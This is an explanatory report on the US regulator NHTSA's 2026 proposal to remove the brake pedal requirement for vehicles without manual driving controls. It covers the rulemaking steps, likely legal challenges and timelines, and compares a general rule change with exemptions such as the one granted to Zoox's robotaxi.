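NHTSA sent its draft on 6 May 2026 to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the part of the White House budget office that reviews significant regulations before agencies publish them. Chemical Facility Security News' *NHTSA Sends FMVSS Update for ADS NPRM to OMB* (2026) noted that the draft was not in the previous Unified Agenda, the government's list of planned rules. On 13 June the same blog reported that OIRA had approved the draft, so the review took at most 38 days.

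NHTSA announced the proposal on 25 June and published it the next day in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Comments were originally due by 27 July, but NHTSA (2026) extended the deadline to 26 August at the request of the law firm Varnum. This gave the public two months to respond, about twice as long as for the related proposals on gear displays and tire placards.

In its press release, NHTSA said only that it had "commenced rulemaking" on a measure that "would eliminate" the brake pedal requirement. Some reports wrongly treated the change as complete. J. J. Keller's *Commonsense update to AV brake pedal requirements* (2026) stated on 2 July that NHTSA had "recently removed the mandate", and the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update* later described the June document in similar terms.

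At least two organizations filed critical comments on the last day of the comment period. The Transportation Trades Department, AFL-CIO (2026), a federation of transport unions, asked NHTSA to withdraw the proposal and write enforceable standards for automated vehicles first. It also endorsed the comments of its member, the Transport Workers Union. AAMVA, which wants to keep manual brake controls, asked NHTSA to defer the amendment until the agency has settled how a passenger can make the vehicle stop.

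### Answering the comments

Federal administrative law requires NHTSA to consider the comments and explain the basis for its final rule. Courts have read this as a duty to answer every significant comment, meaning one that, if correct, would give the agency reason to change the rule. NHTSA does not have to agree with critics or answer points unrelated to the proposal. When it proposed removing an obsolete roof strength standard, for example, it received a single comment. It found the comment outside the scope of the proposal and removed the standard this year (*Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards No. 216; Roof Crush Resistance*, 2026).

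NHTSA could respond similarly to the unions' request for a complete framework, which goes far beyond brakes. Carrier Management (2022) reported that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, had the same worry about the 2022 crash protection rule, which it thought would open the market to automated vehicles before any rules governed how they drive. NHTSA issued that rule anyway. But the answer it gave in 2022 may not be enough this time, because brakes have much more to do with how a vehicle drives than seats and air bags do.

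AAMVA's comment is harder to dismiss because it concerns what should replace the brake pedal. Sidley points to a footnote in which NHTSA says it is "taking no position at this time" on how a passenger should be able to tell the vehicle to stop. NHTSA can defend that choice, but it will have to give reasons.

NHTSA could also change the proposal in response to comments. The final rule may differ from the draft as long as the public could reasonably have expected the change. If the differences are too great, NHTSA has to publish a supplemental notice and take comments again. Safety+Health's *New requirements for automatic braking and electronic logging* (2026) mentions a second reason for a supplemental notice, which is that considerable time has passed since the first one. A requirement for a passenger stop button might well need a supplemental notice, since the June proposal deliberately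 left the subject open.

NHTSA may also abandon a proposal. On the day it announced the brake amendment, it withdrew a January 2025 plan for a voluntary program in which developers of automated vehicles would have reported data to the agency, according to *The On-Ramp* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Venable. Nothing suggests that NHTSA will withdraw the brake proposal under the present leadership.

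### The Vehicle Safety Act's tests

Under the Act, every safety standard must be practicable, meet the need for motor vehicle safety and be stated in objective terms. NHTSA must also consider whether a standard is reasonable and appropriate for the type of vehicle it covers.

The practicability test mostly protects manufacturers from requirements they cannot meet. In 1978, in *Paccar v. NHTSA*, a federal appeals court suspended parts of the brake standard for heavy trucks because the antilock equipment needed to comply had proved unreliable on the road. The current proposal should pass with little trouble, because no manufacturer would have to remove a pedal and the Virginia Tech researchers have shown that a computer can carry out some of the brake tests.

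The objectivity test may cause more difficulty. In 1972, in *Chrysler v. Department of Transportation*, another appeals court held that a compliance test must give identical results under identical conditions and rest on instrument readings rather than anyone's opinion. The court upheld most of a standard on automatic crash protection but rejected the test dummy, because NHTSA had specified it so loosely that two compliant dummies could give different results in the same crash.

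The brake proposal has a similar weakness because it is unclear which electronic message marks the start of the measurement. Unless the final rule defines that point more precisely, two laboratories could test the same car and record different stopping distances.

NHTSA and its critics disagree most about the remaining test, the need for safety. The Act defines safety as protection against unreasonable risk, so NHTSA doesn't have to show that a car without a pedal is risk-free. It mainly argues that every vehicle would still have to stop within the same distance. The critics reply that a pedal also lets a person decide to stop, which a stopping-distance test doesn't measure.

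### The final rule and its effective date

Because OIRA reviewed the proposal, it will presumably review the final rule too, which normally takes up to 90 days. OIRA lists the rules it receives on a public website, so an entry there would probably be the first sign that NHTSA had finished its work. Not every related rule needs this review. In its March proposal on gear displays, NHTSA said the change was not significant enough to require it.

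Under the Vehicle Safety Act, a final rule would normally take effect between 180 days and one year after NHTSA issues it. The agency can choose another date if it finds good cause and publishes its reasons. A separate law requires at least 30 days between publication and the effective date, except for rules that relieve a restriction.

NHTSA has proposed to make the gear display amendment effective immediately, reasoning that nobody needs time to prepare for the removal of a requirement. The same reasoning would largely apply to the brake rule, because its new requirements, such as the warning light for passengers, would apply only to vehicles that manufacturers cannot certify today without an exemption. If NHTSA instead kept to the usual minimum of 180 days and published the brake rule on 31 December 2026, the rule would take effect on 29 June 2027 at the earliest.

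### Petitions for reconsideration

Anyone may petition NHTSA to reconsider a final rule within 45 days of its publication. A petition does not suspend the rule unless NHTSA decides otherwise. Companies often file these petitions, many of them to seek more time or technical corrections.

NHTSA can change a rule's deadlines even after issuing it. In December 2024, it ordered manufacturers to make event data recorders, which store data from the moments around a crash, capture the 20 seconds before a crash instead of 5. Industry groups and manufacturers petitioned, citing engineering problems. Venable reports that NHTSA proposed a slower timetable in November 2025 and adopted it in May 2026, with full compliance due only in September 2031.

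The other rule, from May 2024, requires automatic emergency braking in light vehicles. After petitions from the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, Toyota, Volkswagen and others, NHTSA (2024) amended the rule that November. A lawsuit and a freeze by the Trump administration followed. Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026) wrote in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* in April that manufacturers were still "in limbo" about when the rule would apply and in what form.

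Both rules imposed new costs on manufacturers, while the brake amendment would mostly remove costs, so manufacturers have less reason to fight it. They might still petition over the test procedure or the warning light. Safety groups and unions could petition too, but the agency is unlikely to change its mind within weeks of rejecting their comments.

### What a court would ask

The Act gives a person "adversely affected" by a new or amended standard 59 days to challenge it in a federal court of appeals. A critic of the brake rule would first have to show that they were adversely affected. In 2008, the appeals court in Washington, D.C. dismissed a challenge by Public Citizen to a standard on tire pressure warnings because the consumer group had not shown that the standard's alleged defects substantially increased its members' risk of injury. Opponents of the brake rule could face the same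 problem, especially while few vehicles without pedals are on the road.

If a challenger got past this obstacle, the leading precedent would be *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1983. That case also concerned NHTSA's decision to drop a safety requirement. In 1977, the Department of Transportation had told manufacturers to install either airbags or self-fastening seat belts in new cars. The department estimated that this would prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. In 1981, under a new administration, NHTSA rescinded the requirement before it took effect.

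NHTSA acted because manufacturers planned to meet the requirement almost entirely with automatic belts, most of which people could detach and leave detached. The agency concluded that it could no longer be confident of a significant safety benefit. State Farm and other insurance companies sued.

The Supreme Court held that an agency that revokes a safety standard must justify itself under the same test as an agency that adopts one. It rejected the car industry's argument that dropping a rule was like declining to write one, a choice that courts review very lightly. Under this test, an agency's action is arbitrary, and therefore unlawful, if the agency relied on factors that Congress did not want it to consider, ignored an important aspect of the problem, or explained its decision in a way that contradicts the evidence or is too implausible to reflect expert judgment. A court may not uphold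 the decision for reasons that the agency did not give.

NHTSA failed this test in two ways. All nine justices agreed that it should have considered requiring airbags, since the weakness of detachable belts was no reason to reject airbags. Five also held that the agency had dismissed the belts too quickly. An automatic belt works until someone detaches it, so at least some people who never fastened ordinary belts might have stayed protected. The Court sent the matter back to NHTSA for further consideration.

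The other four justices would have accepted the agency's view of the belts. Justice Rehnquist wrote for them that a change of administration is a perfectly reasonable basis for reassessing a rule's costs and benefits. In *FCC v. Fox* in 2009, the Court held that an agency changing its policy must acknowledge the change and give good reasons for it, but need not prove the new policy better than the old one. The agency must give a fuller explanation if the new policy rests on facts that contradict its earlier findings.

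NHTSA is in a stronger position now than it was in 1981. It would keep the main performance requirement, and the foot brake was designed for a driver, which these vehicles don't have. The agency has also never estimated that pedals in driverless vehicles would save thousands of lives.

The proposal's weakest point is probably the one that resembles the airbag question. A court could ask why, if a pedal is the wrong control for a passenger, NHTSA did not require a safer one, such as a button for requesting a stop. The agency plans to rely on its power to order recalls for now and on performance standards later. Courts often let agencies address a problem in stages, so this might suffice, but only if NHTSA explains why the first stage is safe before the later ones exist. A final rule would be vulnerable in court if it ignored the point the agency made in 2019 about braking for obstacles.

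If a legal challenge succeeded, the court could annul the amendment, which would restore the brake pedal requirement, or leave the amendment in force while NHTSA improved its reasoning.

### How long could it take?

The table compares the brake proposal with other NHTSA rulemakings. Its dates come from the sources already named, from NHTSA's *Removing Obsolete Directives From Phase-In Reporting Requirements* (2026), and, for the tire placards, from National Law Review's *NHTSA’s Commitment to a Federal AV Standard* (2026).

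| Rulemaking | Proposed | Final | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash protection without manual controls | March 2020 | March 2022 | 2 years |
| Emergency braking for heavy trucks | July 2023 | None by July 2026 | Over 3 years |
| Obsolete reporting directives | May 2025 | June 2026 | 1 year |
| Obsolete roof standard | May 2025 | June 2026 | 1 year |
| Slower timetable for event data recorders | November 2025 | May 2026 | 6 months |
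| Gear displays | 16 March 2026 | None by 3 December 2026 | Over 8 months |
| Tire placards | 1 April 2026 | None by 3 December 2026 | 8 months |
| Brakes | 26 June 2026 | None by 3 December 2026 | Over 5 months |

Even uncontroversial rules can be slow. The proposal to delete the obsolete reporting directives took a year to finalize, although nobody commented on it. NHTSA had not finished the gear display proposal, which would exempt vehicles without manual controls from a single requirement.

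NHTSA treats these rules as a priority. Sidley's *The Department of Transportation's 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026) counts at least fifteen rulemakings on automated vehicles across NHTSA and the federal truck safety agency. The department labels the amendments to the safety standards "deregulatory" under an executive order that requires agencies to identify ten existing regulations for repeal whenever they propose a new one. Sidley suggests that the amendments could therefore clear the way for new rules elsewhere, which gives the department another reason to finish them. Sidley's account, published on 7 July, gives no target date for a final brake rule.

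The brake amendment is longer and more technical than the spring proposals, and it has drawn organized opposition, so a final rule seems more likely in 2027 than in the last weeks of 2026. If NHTSA also waits the usual 180 days before the rule takes effect, the foot brake requirement could remain in force for these vehicles until late 2027 or 2028.

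## How does a rule change differ from an exemption such as Zoox's?

An exemption lets one company deploy a limited number of vehicles that do not meet a standard, for a limited time and on conditions that NHTSA sets. A rule change rewrites the standard for every manufacturer, with no limit on the number of vehicles and no expiry date. Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox received an exemption on 30 July 2026.

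### What the law allows

Congress gave the Secretary of Transportation the power to grant temporary exemptions, and the Secretary has delegated it to NHTSA. The procedure is in Part 555 of the agency's regulations, so people call these Part 555 exemptions.

To grant an exemption, NHTSA must find that it is consistent with the public interest and the Vehicle Safety Act, and that the application meets at least one of four grounds. The table summarizes the grounds listed in the U.S. Code's *General exemptions*.

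| Ground | What NHTSA must find | Limit on size | Longest period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic hardship | Compliance would cause substantial hardship to a company that has tried in good faith to comply | Company built at most 10,000 vehicles in its latest year | 3 years |
| New safety feature | The exemption would make it easier to develop or field-test a feature at least as safe as the standard | 2,500 vehicles sold in any 12 months | 2 years |
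| Low emissions | The exemption would make it easier to develop or field-test a low-emission vehicle without unreasonably lowering its safety | 2,500 vehicles sold in any 12 months | 2 years |
| Overall safety | Compliance would prevent the sale of a vehicle at least as safe overall as a compliant one | 2,500 vehicles sold in any 12 months | 2 years |

Zoox relied on overall safety as its ground for exemption, which compares whole vehicles, so a company can make up for a missing feature with others that no standard requires. Under the eCFR's *Temporary Exemption from Motor Vehicle Safety and Bumper Standards*, the applicant must explain how its vehicle differs from a compliant one, describe any extra safety features and supply the results of any tests it has run. It must also say whether it intends to comply once the exemption ends.

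The applicant must also show that compliance would prevent the sale of the vehicle. NHTSA evidently applies this test to the vehicle as designed. Taken literally, the test would make little sense for a missing pedal, because a robotaxi company could install one.

NHTSA publishes each exemption application, takes comments and gives public reasons for its decision, but holds no formal hearing. Every exempt vehicle must carry a permanent label that lists the standards it does not have to meet.

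A company that wants to renew its exemption must apply again and meet the same requirements. If it files at least 60 days before the exemption expires, the exemption continues until NHTSA decides. The statute sets no limit on the number of renewals.

NHTSA may grant an exemption on whatever terms it considers appropriate. It must end or modify an exemption that no longer serves the public interest or that a company obtained with false or misleading information. Anyone may petition NHTSA to do so.

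### Exemptions for research and demonstrations

NHTSA also runs the Automated Vehicle Exemption Program, which covers research and demonstrations. The program rests on a different provision, the U.S. Code's *Special exemptions*, which also allows exemptions for training, racing and display. That provision has no 2,500-vehicle cap or two-year limit, and it does not require public comment. NHTSA questions the applicant and then sends its decision by letter.

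NHTSA exempted more than 460 imported automated vehicles for over 360 projects from 2016 through 2025, according to its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), so most projects were probably very small. The exemption program was open only to imported vehicles until April 2025, when NHTSA extended it to vehicles built in the United States.

### Nuro, General Motors and the attempt to speed things up

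NHTSA granted its first Part 555 exemption for an automated vehicle in February 2020. The recipient was Nuro, whose small delivery vehicle carried no people and drove at up to 25 mph (40 km/h). The exemption let Nuro leave out mirrors and a conventional windshield. It did not involve the foot brake requirement, because low-speed vehicles come under a separate, much shorter standard that has no such requirement.

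In 2022 General Motors applied for an exemption for the Origin, a shuttle without a steering wheel or pedals that its subsidiary Cruise planned to run as a robotaxi. Cruise never received the exemption, as the car news site InsideEVs notes, and General Motors shelved the vehicle in 2024.

NHTSA gives two reasons why it has handled such applications slowly. It had tried to write one fixed set of conditions for a vehicle's whole life, even though the vehicle's software and operating area keep changing. It also had to ask applicants repeatedly for more information.

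In June 2025 NHTSA changed how it sets conditions on exemptions. The published decision now contains a lasting condition that keeps the vehicles under the agency's oversight. Details such as where the vehicles may drive go into a separate document, called an operational authorization, which NHTSA can replace as the technology develops or problems appear. The agency therefore needs to assess only what the vehicles can do now. The public can comment on the original application, but NHTSA can later expand the permitted operations without asking for comments again.

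NHTSA issued *Interim Part 555 Guidance and Enhanced Application Instructions* in the summer of 2026 to reduce back-and-forth with applicants. The guidance explains what information the agency finds most useful and has a section on automated vehicles. NHTSA asked for comments within 30 days of 31 July.

On 30 July the agency also announced an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public comments on it. Part 555 exemptions had covered only vehicles built on or after the date of the grant. The rule allows the administrator to extend an exemption to vehicles built earlier, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*. This presumably matters to companies that already have test fleets, such as Zoox.

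### Zoox's claim that it needed no exemption

Zoox first tried to do without an exemption. In July 2022 it announced that it had certified its vehicle as meeting every applicable federal standard. The vehicle is electric and symmetrical, drives in either direction, and has no traditional driving controls. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the closing summary of its investigation, describes Zoox as an outlier in the industry for certifying such a vehicle.

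In September 2022, NHTSA ordered Zoox to explain its reasoning, and in March 2023 it opened a formal investigation. Its staff inspected two of the vehicles and in December 2024 gave Zoox a report listing several apparent violations of the standards.

In its *Request for Exemption under 49 U.S.C. § 30114* (2025), Zoox maintained that it had certified the vehicles in good faith under a reasonable reading of the standards. It argued that NHTSA had already accepted that a vehicle can lack a driver's seat and some manual controls, which arguably left the rules ambiguous. Zoox thought NHTSA could clear up the ambiguity with an interpretation.

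This argument has some force for a steering wheel but is weak for the brakes. In its 2016 reply to Google, six years before Zoox certified its vehicle, NHTSA had ruled out using interpretation to remove the requirement for a foot control.

Zoox applied for a demonstration exemption on 5 June 2025. On 4 August, NHTSA granted it and closed the investigation, which covered 64 vehicles, without making a final finding that Zoox had broken the law. But the agency required the company to cover or remove every statement that the vehicles complied with the standards.

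### A year of free rides

The demonstration exemption let Zoox carry members of the public in Las Vegas, San Francisco and Foster City, California, but not charge them. Zoox had argued that the law on special exemptions does not expressly forbid commercial activity. The ban on fares was one of 28 conditions in the letter that NHTSA (2025) sent to the company. Others included:

- Zoox could use only the vehicles named in the letter, and no more than 50 at once until it had reported on a full month of driving and met with NHTSA.
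- The vehicles had to stay on approved routes and could not drive in heavy rain, snow or fog, or in winds above 25 mph.
- A trained remote assistant had to be on duty at all times, ready to make any vehicle stop or pull over.
- Zoox had to report crashes and injuries within one business day, and any vehicle stuck in a traffic lane for more than two minutes within five.
- Every month it had to report the miles each vehicle had driven and every instance of hard braking or acceleration.

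The threshold for reporting hard braking was at most 0.5 g, or about 4.9 m/s², which is gentler than a stop in the brake standard's cold test. NHTSA therefore learned of every stop as hard as those in the test, and of many gentler ones. The brake standard itself gives the agency no such information about braking in traffic.

NHTSA could modify, suspend or revoke this permission at its discretion. The exemption was due to expire on 4 August 2026.

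### The grant of July 2026

Zoox applied for a Part 555 exemption on 22 August 2025, less than three weeks after it received the demonstration exemption. NHTSA opened the application for public comment in March 2026. The Federal Register's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption From Various Requirements* (2026) lists 120 comments.

Trade associations, Mothers Against Drunk Driving and several disability groups expressed support, while unions and some individuals were critical, according to Inside Global Tech (2026), a blog by the law firm Covington. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, objected, and its general counsel, Peter Kurdock, said in the Associated Press' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026) that "there really was no data behind the promises".

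The public could not fully check that complaint because Zoox had asked NHTSA to keep parts of its application, appendices and later answers confidential, and the docket contains redacted versions. NHTSA saw more than its critics did, so Kurdock's criticism does not show that the agency lacked evidence. Still, outsiders had to comment on a safety case they could not read in full, which is a weakness of the comment process.

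NHTSA announced the grant on 30 July 2026, just over eleven months after Zoox applied. The exemption runs from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028. It began four days before the demonstration exemption was due to expire.

According to the official summary by NHTSA (2026), the exemption covers certain requirements in eight standards:

- No. 103, windshield defrosting and defogging
- No. 104, windshield wiping and washing
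- No. 108, lamps and reflective devices
- No. 111, rear visibility
- No. 135, light vehicle brakes
- No. 201, occupant protection in interior impacts
- No. 205, glazing (window materials)
- No. 208, occupant crash protection

Zoox needs a waiver from the brake standard because its vehicle has no brake pedal. The June proposal would remove the need for that waiver, but not for the other seven.

NHTSA found that the vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that meets all the standards. In an interview for *Amazon's Zoox Wins First US Approval for Paid Robotaxis Without Human Controls* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said that the vehicle's systems exceed the performance the standards require. He added that NHTSA still wanted to make sure the automated driving system would "operate appropriately", which is the purpose of the exemption's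 conditions.

Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years, or 5,000 in all. (NHTSA's announcement makes clear that the limit is annual, though the Associated Press gives 2,500 as the total for both years.) Zoox may not sell them to the public. It must report problems such as crashes and inappropriate stops on the road, and publish maps of where the vehicles operate. All its remote operators must be in the United States. NHTSA can adjust the conditions as it sees how the vehicles perform, and Morrison said the agency could withdraw the exemption over major safety problems.

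Zoox had 105 vehicles earlier in July, about 4% of the number the federal limit now allows it to deploy in a year. It recalled all of them that month for a software update because they might not detect heavy smoke.

The exemption does not replace state and local permits. In California, Zoox would still need permits from the Department of Motor Vehicles and the Public Utilities Commission before launching a paid service. In Las Vegas, Zoox said on 5 August that it would start charging for rides the following week, according to Reuters' *Amazon’s Zoox to start paid robotaxi rides in Vegas next week* (2026). In early September it extended the service to the city's airport, the first airport it has served, according to Fox Business' *Zoox launches robotaxi service at Las Vegas airport* (2026).

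### The two routes side by side

The table compares an exemption on the overall safety ground with the proposed amendment of the brake standard.

| | Part 555 exemption | Amended brake standard |
|---|---|---|
| Who benefits | The company that applied | Every maker of light vehicles without manual driving controls |
| Number of vehicles | 2,500 in any 12 months | No limit |
| Duration | Up to 2 years, renewable | Until NHTSA changes the standard again |
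| Evidence | Company shows NHTSA in advance that the whole vehicle is as safe as a compliant one | Company certifies that the brakes meet the standard, and NHTSA may test them later |
| Conditions | Written for the company and open to change | The same brake requirements for everyone, with no limits on where or how vehicles operate |
| Public comment | On every application and renewal | Once, on the proposed rule |
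| How to undo it | NHTSA ends or modifies it, or lets it expire | A new rulemaking or a successful lawsuit |

Under either route, NHTSA can still investigate vehicles on the road and require a recall if they pose an unreasonable safety risk. Zoox's smoke recall happened while its vehicles were running under the demonstration exemption.

The last row of the table matters most if the design itself proves faulty. NHTSA can withdraw an exemption if it decides the exemption no longer serves the public interest. Restoring the pedal requirement after amending the standard would require another rulemaking, which NHTSA would have to defend in court. The new requirement would also normally apply only to new vehicles, so cars already on the road would keep their design unless NHTSA could show a safety defect.

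### A company that wants to build 10,000 vehicles a year

Amazon hopes to eventually produce up to 10,000 robotaxis a year at a plant near Silicon Valley, the Associated Press reports.

With an exemption on the overall safety ground, the company could deploy a quarter of the vehicles its factory can make. After two years it would have 5,000 on the road instead of 20,000. It would need four years and one renewal of the exemption to deploy the 10,000 it had planned for the first year.

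The cap also makes each vehicle more expensive. If the factory costs $100 million a year to keep open (an invented figure), however many vehicles it makes, that comes to $10,000 per vehicle at its full output of 10,000 and $40,000 at the cap of 2,500. The fixed cost per vehicle would be four times as high under the cap whatever the annual figure. The saving from leaving out the manual controls is small by comparison.

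The hardship ground is not subject to the 2,500-vehicle cap, and a company that built at most 10,000 vehicles in its latest year may apply. But the company would have to show that it had tried in good faith to comply, which is difficult if it left out the pedal on purpose. It must also give a date by which it will either change the design or stop making it. Zoox, as a subsidiary of Amazon, would probably struggle to show economic hardship.

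The limit applies to unusual vehicle designs, not to driverless cars in general, so a company could avoid it by adding a steering wheel and pedals. It could then build all 10,000 vehicles with the same driving software and no exemption, as long as they met the other standards.

An exemption's two-year limit may worry investors as much as the cap does, since a factory takes much longer than that to pay for itself. To keep its exemption in force while NHTSA considers a renewal, Zoox must file by 1 June 2028. If the agency again takes eleven months, it will decide around May 2029, under the next president.

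If NHTSA amended every standard the design doesn't meet, none of this would apply. The company could certify its design once and build as many vehicles as it could sell. NHTSA expects that individual exemptions may no longer be necessary once it finishes updating the standards.

### What is gained and lost with a general rule

The clearest advantage of a rule change is that it would give small companies the same rights as Amazon, which owns Zoox, on the same day. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues that Zoox now has the advantages of an incumbent and might shape the rules for everyone else, because NHTSA's oversight is supposed to evolve "as Zoox's technology advances". Other companies can apply for their own exemptions, but each has to prepare a case and wait for a decision, which a small company may not be able to afford.

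A general rule would also free NHTSA's staff from assessing vehicles one at a time. Its requirements would be public, while parts of Zoox's safety case are confidential.

The rule change would remove the advance review of the whole vehicle. Before Zoox could charge passengers, NHTSA had to be satisfied that the vehicle was safe enough overall, and Zoox's application described the automated driving system and how the company would operate it. Under the amended brake standard, NHTSA would not have to review the driving software before a company certified its brakes.

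A rule change would also remove the conditions attached to the exemption, because a brake standard cannot require a company to publish maps, keep its remote operators in the country or refrain from selling its vehicles to private owners.

The reporting conditions may be the greatest loss. According to the Associated Press, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that most companies do not report how many miles their automated vehicles drive, which makes it impossible to calculate a crash rate. Zoox's demonstration exemption required it to report those miles every month for each vehicle. A separate NHTSA order, which the agency plans to make a permanent regulation, requires all operators of automated vehicles to report certain crashes, but crash counts are hard to interpret without mileage.

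However, tying these conditions to a missing pedal is somewhat arbitrary. A converted car with a steering wheel needs no exemption, so NHTSA has no opportunity to impose the conditions on it, even if its software is worse than Zoox's. Most of the conditions concern how the vehicle drives and how the company supervises it, which matter just as much when the vehicle has a pedal that nobody uses.

It would be better to apply the useful exemption conditions, especially mileage reporting, to every driverless fleet. NHTSA has started work on performance requirements for automated driving systems, and Morrison expects the first by the end of the Trump administration. If the agency finishes amending the old standards first, vehicles without pedals will lose their special oversight before any general requirements replace it.

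After the brake amendment took effect, Zoox would still need its exemption from parts of the other seven standards. NHTSA could keep the exemption's conditions in place as long as Zoox needed an exemption from even one of those standards.

### Bills in Congress

Only Congress can raise the limit of 2,500, because the statute sets it. In 2017, the House of Representatives passed the SELF DRIVE Act, which would have raised the limit in steps to 100,000 vehicles a year for each manufacturer, but the Senate never passed it.

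A new bill, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, would direct NHTSA to write safety regulations for automated vehicles and permit developers to remove manual driving controls. If Congress gave that permission directly, the size of the cap on exempted vehicles would matter much less to companies like Zoox.

The Motor Vehicle Modernization Act of 2026 would give NHTSA one year to approve or deny an exemption request. This deadline would have made no difference to Zoox, which got its answer within a year. It would have helped General Motors, which waited more than two years for a decision on the Origin, though a deadline can also lead to a quick refusal.

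Both bills were still before Congress at the end of June 2026, when Inside Global Tech called the path to a comprehensive federal framework uncertain. A third bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, had gone further, winning approval from the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee in late May. It would set federal safety requirements for automated commercial vehicles such as trucks, but would not direct NHTSA to write a similar framework for cars.

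## Would this rule alone let a company sell a robotaxi with no controls?

No. The brake rule would remove the most explicit obstacle to a vehicle with no steering wheel or pedals, but several other federal standards were also written for vehicles with a driver. NHTSA is amending them separately. By early December 2026, it had proposed changes to six standards, including the one for brakes, and announced plans for five more, but it had not finalized any of the changes.

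### The other standards that assume a driver

The table covers the ten standards other than the brake standard. The changes apply to vehicles without manual driving controls.

| Standard | What it demands now | Change | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101, controls and displays | Controls the driver can reach and displays the driver can see | No details yet | Planned |
| 102, gear display | Gear positions shown in the driver's view | No display needed | Proposed 16 March 2026 |
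| 103, defrosting; 104, wiping | Systems that keep the windshield clear | Neither standard would apply | Proposed 16 March 2026 |
| 108, lighting | Some lights that a person controls by hand or foot | Unnecessary manual controls dropped | Proposed 23 October 2026 |
| 110, tire placard | Placard on the "driver's side" | Placard on the left side, or elsewhere with NHTSA's approval | Proposed 1 April 2026 |
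| 111, rear visibility | Mirrors and a backup camera | New requirements for detecting test objects | Planned |
| 126, stability control | A system that helps prevent skids, tested by turning the steering wheel | Provision for vehicles with no steering wheel | Planned |
| 201 and 208, interior and crash protection | Sun visors and warning labels, among much else | Sun visor requirement revised | Planned |

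The gear display is the simplest case. It helps keep drivers from choosing the wrong gear, which can make a car accelerate unexpectedly. In NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Modernization of FMVSS No. 102* (2026), the agency reasons that an automated driving system does not need the display because it already has information on which gear it has selected. The display would not help passengers either, because it does not show them what the vehicle will do next. The amendment adds nine words to the standard.

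The windshield proposal goes further by exempting these vehicles from two entire standards. Both are meant to give a driver a clear view, but an automated driving system also needs one, through its cameras and other sensors. NHTSA (2026) warns that a vehicle could have a safety defect if its manufacturer fails to monitor the sensors and clear obstructions from them. The agency also expects manufacturers to help passengers get out safely, for example by using the sensors to warn them of hazards outside.

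This would replace a test with a general duty. For cars with a driver, the same proposal would require the defroster to clear all of the windshield's critical area within 30 minutes, but there is no such test for a camera lens. NHTSA could act against a company whose sensors ice over, but probably only after someone noticed the problem on the road.

The lighting proposal covers the headlamp and turn signal controls. In 2016, NHTSA refused to interpret its rules as letting Google leave these out. *Blue-green lights could signal driverless operation under NHTSA proposal* (Garner-Bunch, 2026) reports that the agency now wants to eliminate unnecessary manual controls. The proposal would also allow cyan marker lights that identify a driverless vehicle. *The NHTSA Wants Custom Lights To Identify Driverless Cars* (O'Neill, 2026) notes that these lights would be optional.

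Carter (2026), in *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes*, describes Tesla as the only company with a car without a steering wheel. That overlooks Zoox, whose exemption covers parts of the same lighting standard. Tesla may benefit most, but it would not be the only company to benefit.

The planned changes may take more work. Sidley reports that NHTSA intends to set rear visibility rules as "functional requirements pertaining to detection of the test cylinders", the objects it uses to check what a driver can see behind the car. A manufacturer could then leave out the mirrors but would have to show that the vehicle detects the cylinders some other way. NHTSA also has to find a way to run the stability control test without a steering wheel, much as it did for testing brakes without a pedal.

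The plans for the two occupant protection standards are narrower because the 2022 crash protection rule already dealt with most references to a driver. The remaining references mainly concern the sun visor.

The status of Standard No. 101 is the least clear. NHTSA named it in July among the standards it intends to update, but Sidley's count of ten standards across eight rulemakings in the department's July agenda seems to leave it out.

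### Does any standard require a steering wheel or an accelerator?

No federal standard expressly requires a steering wheel or an accelerator pedal. NHTSA agreed in its 2016 letter to Google that none requires a steering wheel. *DOT ready to put the brakes on brake pedal requirement* (Cannon, 2026) reports that the agency has since confirmed the same for the accelerator pedal to a trucking magazine. Of the three main driving controls, only the brake pedal is mandatory.

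There is no steering wheel mandate to repeal, although press coverage has sometimes suggested otherwise. Transport Topics' *DOT Moves to Scrap Brake Pedal Rule for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) called it unclear whether regulators planned to adjust rules related to steering wheels. In July, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, told CNBC that it makes no sense to require manual controls in a vehicle that no human will ever drive. Carscoops' *The Feds Might Let Robotaxis Skip The Steering Wheel* took this as a sign that a ruling on steering wheels might follow.

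Some standards regulate the steering wheel in cars that have one. Standard No. 204, for instance, limits how far a crash may push the wheel back toward the driver. Inside Global Tech (2026) lists it among the standards affected by 14 final rules that NHTSA published on 3 June, but those rules removed obsolete text and had nothing to do with robotaxis.

A standard can also create a need for a steering wheel without explicitly requiring one. The best example is the stability control standard, whose test consists of turning the wheel in a set pattern and measuring how the car responds. A manufacturer is free to leave out the wheel, but it must then find another basis for certifying that the car would pass, which may be difficult.

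### Would exemptions become unnecessary?

NHTSA says that individual exemptions "may no longer be necessary" once it has finished its updates. One way to check this is to compare its list of updates with the parts of eight standards from which it exempted Zoox's vehicle.

Seven of the eight standards are on the list. The eighth is Standard No. 205, on window materials. Unless NHTSA adds it or Zoox changes its windows, Zoox will still need an exemption after all the announced updates are complete. The updates to the other seven may not be enough either. For example, an amendment about sun visors would be enough for Nos. 201 and 208 only if sun visors are the only reason Zoox doesn't meet them.

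Zoox has no exemption from four of the standards that NHTSA plans to change: those on controls and displays, gear displays, tire placards and stability control. It presumably found a way to certify its vehicle under them. In some cases that is easy, since a company can fit a small gear display that nobody needs. NHTSA believes companies would rather seek an exemption than fit one. That may be true of a company that has to apply for other exemptions anyway, but avoiding a gear display would be an odd reason to accept the cap on production that comes with an exemption.

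The obstacles that matter most are those where compliance would spoil the design, as a foot brake would and a placard would not.

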